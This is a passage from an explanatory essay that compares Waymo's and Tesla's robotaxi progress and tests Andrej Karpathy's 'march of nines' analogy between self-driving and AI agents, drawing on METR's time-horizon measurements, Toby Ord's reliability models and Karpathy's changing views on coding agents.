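| Area | 15 US metropolitan areas (October 2026) | 7 US cities (October 2026) | Herger; DoNews |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (average, April–June 2026) | 558,000 (best week as of October 2026) | Lambert |
| Total driverless miles | 271.3 million (June 2026) | 3.1 million (18 October 2026) | Waymo; DoNews |

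On 2 December Tesla announced a total of 10 million "autonomous" miles, without saying whether that included supervised driving. If it didn't, the robotaxis had averaged more than a million miles a week since 18 October, about twice their best week up to then. At that rate Tesla would be catching up with Waymo fast.

Karpathy's claim that cost would keep Waymo small looks wrong so far. He may still be right that Waymo is uneconomical, but only figures for its costs and revenue per ride could show whether he is.

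### What would settle it

The strict test of Karpathy's comparison is which company earns more from self-driving in 2034, but some results could make the outcome fairly clear much sooner.

The strongest evidence for Karpathy's argument would be Tesla letting ordinary owners of HW4 cars use them without supervising the driving, across most of the country and with a good safety record. Waymo has no fleet of customer-owned cars in which it could enable driverless operation, so Karpathy would be right about the most important part of his argument. If Tesla instead has to build a new vehicle for every robotaxi, it is in the same business as Waymo, and the cheaper and safer service should win.

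Safety will take longer to compare. Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without a serious-injury crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars beat the human benchmark Waymo uses, and about 300 million to show that they match Waymo. Austin is the best place to compare the two companies because both run many cars there, but the comparison would have to count the same kinds of crash over the same months.

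Either company could also settle whether cameras alone are enough by changing the sensors it uses. If Waymo dropped lidar and its crash rate stayed the same, Karpathy would have been right that the extra sensors weren't worth their cost. Tesla would be conceding that cameras weren't enough if it added lidar to its robotaxis.

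## From cars to AI agents: the analogy and its objections

Karpathy compared self-driving with the rest of AI in his January 2024 essay *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. He called automated driving "a very good early case study of the societal dynamics of increasing automation", according to *Karpathy*, a thread on the Tesla Motors Club forum. The essay covered how people react to automation as well as how engineers make progress. Karpathy expected most people to stare at a newly automated job and then shrug, as San Franciscans had done with driverless cars. He expected others to resist, as protesters in the city had done by putting traffic cones on the cars.

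In his June 2025 Y Combinator talk, Karpathy used the case study to advise founders to build partly autonomous products with an "autonomy slider", which sets how much the AI does before a person checks it. In the code editor Cursor, the AI can finish a line, rewrite a file or work on a whole project. He compared the choice to Iron Man's suit, which can strengthen its wearer or fly on its own, and said that for now founders should build the kind that strengthens its wearer. An agent that produces 10,000 lines of code at once is little help to him, because he still has to check them.

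Autopilot was his model for such a product. A slide that Wang recorded lists it beside Cursor, with a slider running from Level 1 to Level 4. So his advice to founders was essentially Tesla's strategy of selling a supervised version early and giving the software more of the work as failures become rarer.

In the same talk he objected to people calling 2025 "the year of agents", and said this was the decade of agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps. When Patel asked him in October what would take so long, Karpathy compared agents to an employee or intern one would want to hire. He used coding agents every day and found them impressive, but as employees "they just don't work". He said they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't use a computer properly and didn't remember what someone had told them. He based the ten years on intuition, not a calculation. He thought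 the problems were solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade to me".

Most of the items on that list are abilities that agents lack. An agent that forgets last week's instructions needs a way to learn, and making it more reliable at what it already does won't give it one. The march of nines is a separate reason to expect slow progress, and it is the one Karpathy took from cars.

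### Why agents might need the same nines

Karpathy told Patel that rare errors can do serious harm in software for real users, much as they can in driving. One mistake can open a security hole and leak millions of people's Social Security numbers. He made an exception for "vibe coding", his term for letting an AI write code without really checking it, which suits hobby projects.

Patel added that agents work fast, so they would do the equivalent of a human driver's seven years between mistakes in much less time. They can also work in parallel. If each of a thousand copies made one catastrophic mistake in seven years, together they would make one every two and a half days.

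Long tasks make the problem worse. If a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task only 37% of the time.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine lets the agent take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. But the table assumes that steps fail independently and that one failure ruins the task. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes gains a nine, even if it makes just as many. Coding agents can do this because they can run their code, read the error message and try again, whereas a car that has pulled out in front of a lorry can't undo its mistake.

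### Patel's objections

Patel argued that self-driving teams spent much of their time on perception and common sense, which language models already have. He reasoned that putting an agent into a new kind of work should therefore be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy replied that the models still have many gaps and don't offer "magical generalization". He also suggested that a special-purpose system may be harder to build than one that gets its skills from general training, which if anything supports Patel.

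Waymo's spread to 15 metropolitan areas suggests that Patel is right about cities, but the same may not hold for professions. Phoenix and Atlanta have the same kind of traffic lights, whereas an agent that writes good code may be poor at negotiating a contract.

Patel also pointed out that a car has to react almost instantly, which limits the size of its neural network, while most office work can wait. Karpathy thought this was roughly right, though he expected speed to matter once AI was doing office work on a huge scale. The extra time can also make an agent more reliable, because it can test its work or have a second agent review it before anyone uses the result.

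Karpathy gave the most ground on the objection about cost, which is that each additional robotaxi requires a car, while another copy of a model requires only computing power. He agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world" and said he would expect much faster adoption. That weakens the analogy considerably. If agents have no counterpart to the small, unprofitable fleets he complained of, the useful precedent is how long it took to make a car drive well enough. That took Waymo about 11 years, from 2009 until it opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020.

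Another objection is that early self-driving systems relied on hand-written code, an approach few engineers would choose today. Perhaps Tesla lost years to this code before neural networks replaced it, and language models, which learn nearly everything from data, will avoid the delay. Tesla's later record suggests that the code explains only part of the delay. By June 2025 a single network was driving the car, yet Electrek estimated that FSD was still far from driverless.

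Brooks went further than Karpathy and treated autonomous driving as a "very low bound" on AGI, meaning that AGI should arrive well after self-driving cars. That may still be true of AGI, but self-driving is a poor guide to when AI will manage other jobs. AI models can now complete software tasks that would take a professional a full day, as *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* notes, even though self-driving cars have not yet removed the need for driving licences.

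Karpathy's last point was about obstacles outside the technology. He asked Patel what AI agents would have as equivalents to the law, the insurance, the hidden remote workers and the cone on the Waymo. These could hold back even a reliable agent, since somebody has to pay when it deletes a customer's records. But a company can usually let an agent work on the company's code without asking a regulator, whereas Waymo needed permission to operate on public streets. The delays should be longest in work such as medicine, where the law already requires a licensed person.

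### How reliable are agents on long tasks?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

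In early 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The 80% horizon grew much less, from 15 minutes to about an hour. METR describes the two trends as very similar over the longer run, but *METR Time Horizons Now 10x Year* noted that they had begun to diverge.

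Even 80% is less than one nine, so applying Karpathy's nines to agents requires extrapolation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple way to do this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a human would take. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-day tasks succeeds a quarter of the time on two-day tasks. Under this assumption, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, and each further nine divides it by about ten.

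The horizon has to double 3.3 times to recover that factor of ten. Ord used METR's original estimate of seven months per doubling, which gives about two years per nine. That is close to the 1.7 to 2.5 years implied by Karpathy's recollection of Tesla. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) later estimated that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, which would cut the time per nine to about 14 months. On this model, Karpathy's rule holds for calendar time, but the model doesn't show how much work each nine takes.

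Ord has since given up the assumption of a constant failure rate, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. He was convinced by Hamilton (2026), which reanalysed METR's data with a model in which the rate can change during a task, and found that the failure rate fell as the task went on for every AI model tested. A falling rate improves the odds on very long tasks, but it also means that more of the failures come early, so an agent is less reliable on short tasks than Ord had thought.

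With the value Ord gives as typical of AI agents, each added nine of reliability cuts the length of feasible tasks by a factor of about 46 instead of ten. Regaining that length takes 5.5 doublings, or about two years even at the faster pace. An agent that succeeds 50% of the time on 12-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about ten minutes under the old model and 37 seconds under the new one.

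Both figures are estimates, not measurements. Hamilton's model and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, yet their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of 20, and Ord calls those horizons "deeply uncertain". Hamilton thought it could take 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks to distinguish the two models. RAND found the same difficulty in proving that self-driving cars are safe. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, partly because a few faulty tasks could distort it. It also warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so its tests are also of limited use for the strongest models.

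One of METR's results suggests that the 100-step table is too simple. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure therefore came from the choice of task rather than bad luck along the way. Just as Waymo chose its cities, a company can learn which tasks an agent can handle and give it only those, getting high reliability without waiting for a better model.

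### Tests, reviewers and proofs

METR scores its tasks automatically, but code can pass an automatic test and still be unfit to use. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers, the people who look after a software project, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark. They objected to the quality of the code and to broken conventions.

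Taken as a success rate, one half is about 0.3 nines. That supports Karpathy's point about the gap between a demo and a product, but it doesn't show that agents are dangerous. A maintainer who rejects a change has caught the problem before it reaches any users, and usually loses only time.

Software also has a kind of evidence that cars lack. Programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never do a certain thing, such as crash with a memory error, and a computer can check every step of the proof. The proof replaces the enormous number of trial runs a tester would otherwise need.

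But a proof covers only the property that someone has written down. Engineers can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has exactly defined good driving, or a program that does what the customer wanted. Proofs can therefore let software skip the march of nines for some kinds of failure but not for others.

Karpathy himself has given a reason why coding might advance faster than driving did. In a November 2025 post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he argued that AI improves most at tasks it can practise, where it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each. Code meets all three conditions, but driving meets them only in simulation, and a lot of office work has no automatic score.

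### What Karpathy thinks of agents now

In October 2025 Karpathy found agents of little use for building nanochat, his small open-source version of ChatGPT. They kept misreading its unusual code because they defaulted to the standard way of doing things. By March 2026 he had built autoresearch, a system in which a coding agent runs hundreds of experiments to improve nanochat's training.

Karpathy dates the change to December. He wrote that Claude and Codex crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" that month, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. In a February post reproduced by Willison (2026), he said that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". On No Priors in March, he said he had gone from writing about 80% of his code himself to delegating about 80% of it, in remarks quoted by The AI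 Corner.

He later told the investment firm Sequoia, "I can't remember the last time I corrected it", Analytics Drift reported. The remark is striking from someone so unimpressed by demos, but it is weak evidence of reliability, because he also said he trusted the system more and more, and people who check less find fewer mistakes. He still saw a role for himself, saying in a 2026 interview quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that "you can't outsource your understanding" and that he was becoming the bottleneck because he had to know what was worth building.

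By June 2026 Karpathy was working for Anthropic and praising its new model, Claude Fable 5. He wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that his own demand for it was growing. His enthusiasm predates the job, but he now praises Anthropic's products as an employee.

A sudden change like the one in December can be consistent with a slow march of nines. In the table above, one more nine raises success on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. To a programmer, that would feel like the difference between an agent that doesn't work and one that does, even if that nine had taken as long as any other.

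Karpathy doesn't withdraw the ten-year estimate in any of the posts Willison collected up to June 2026. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* says that he "completely reversed his view", which fairly describes the change in his opinion of coding agents. But the estimate was for agents that could replace an employee, a distinction Willison drew as soon as the Patel interview came out. A coding agent can do most of a programmer's typing and still be unable to learn a job over several months as a new hire would. Karpathy could therefore have changed his mind about coding agents without abandoning the estimate, though he hasn't said whether he still thinks ten years is right.
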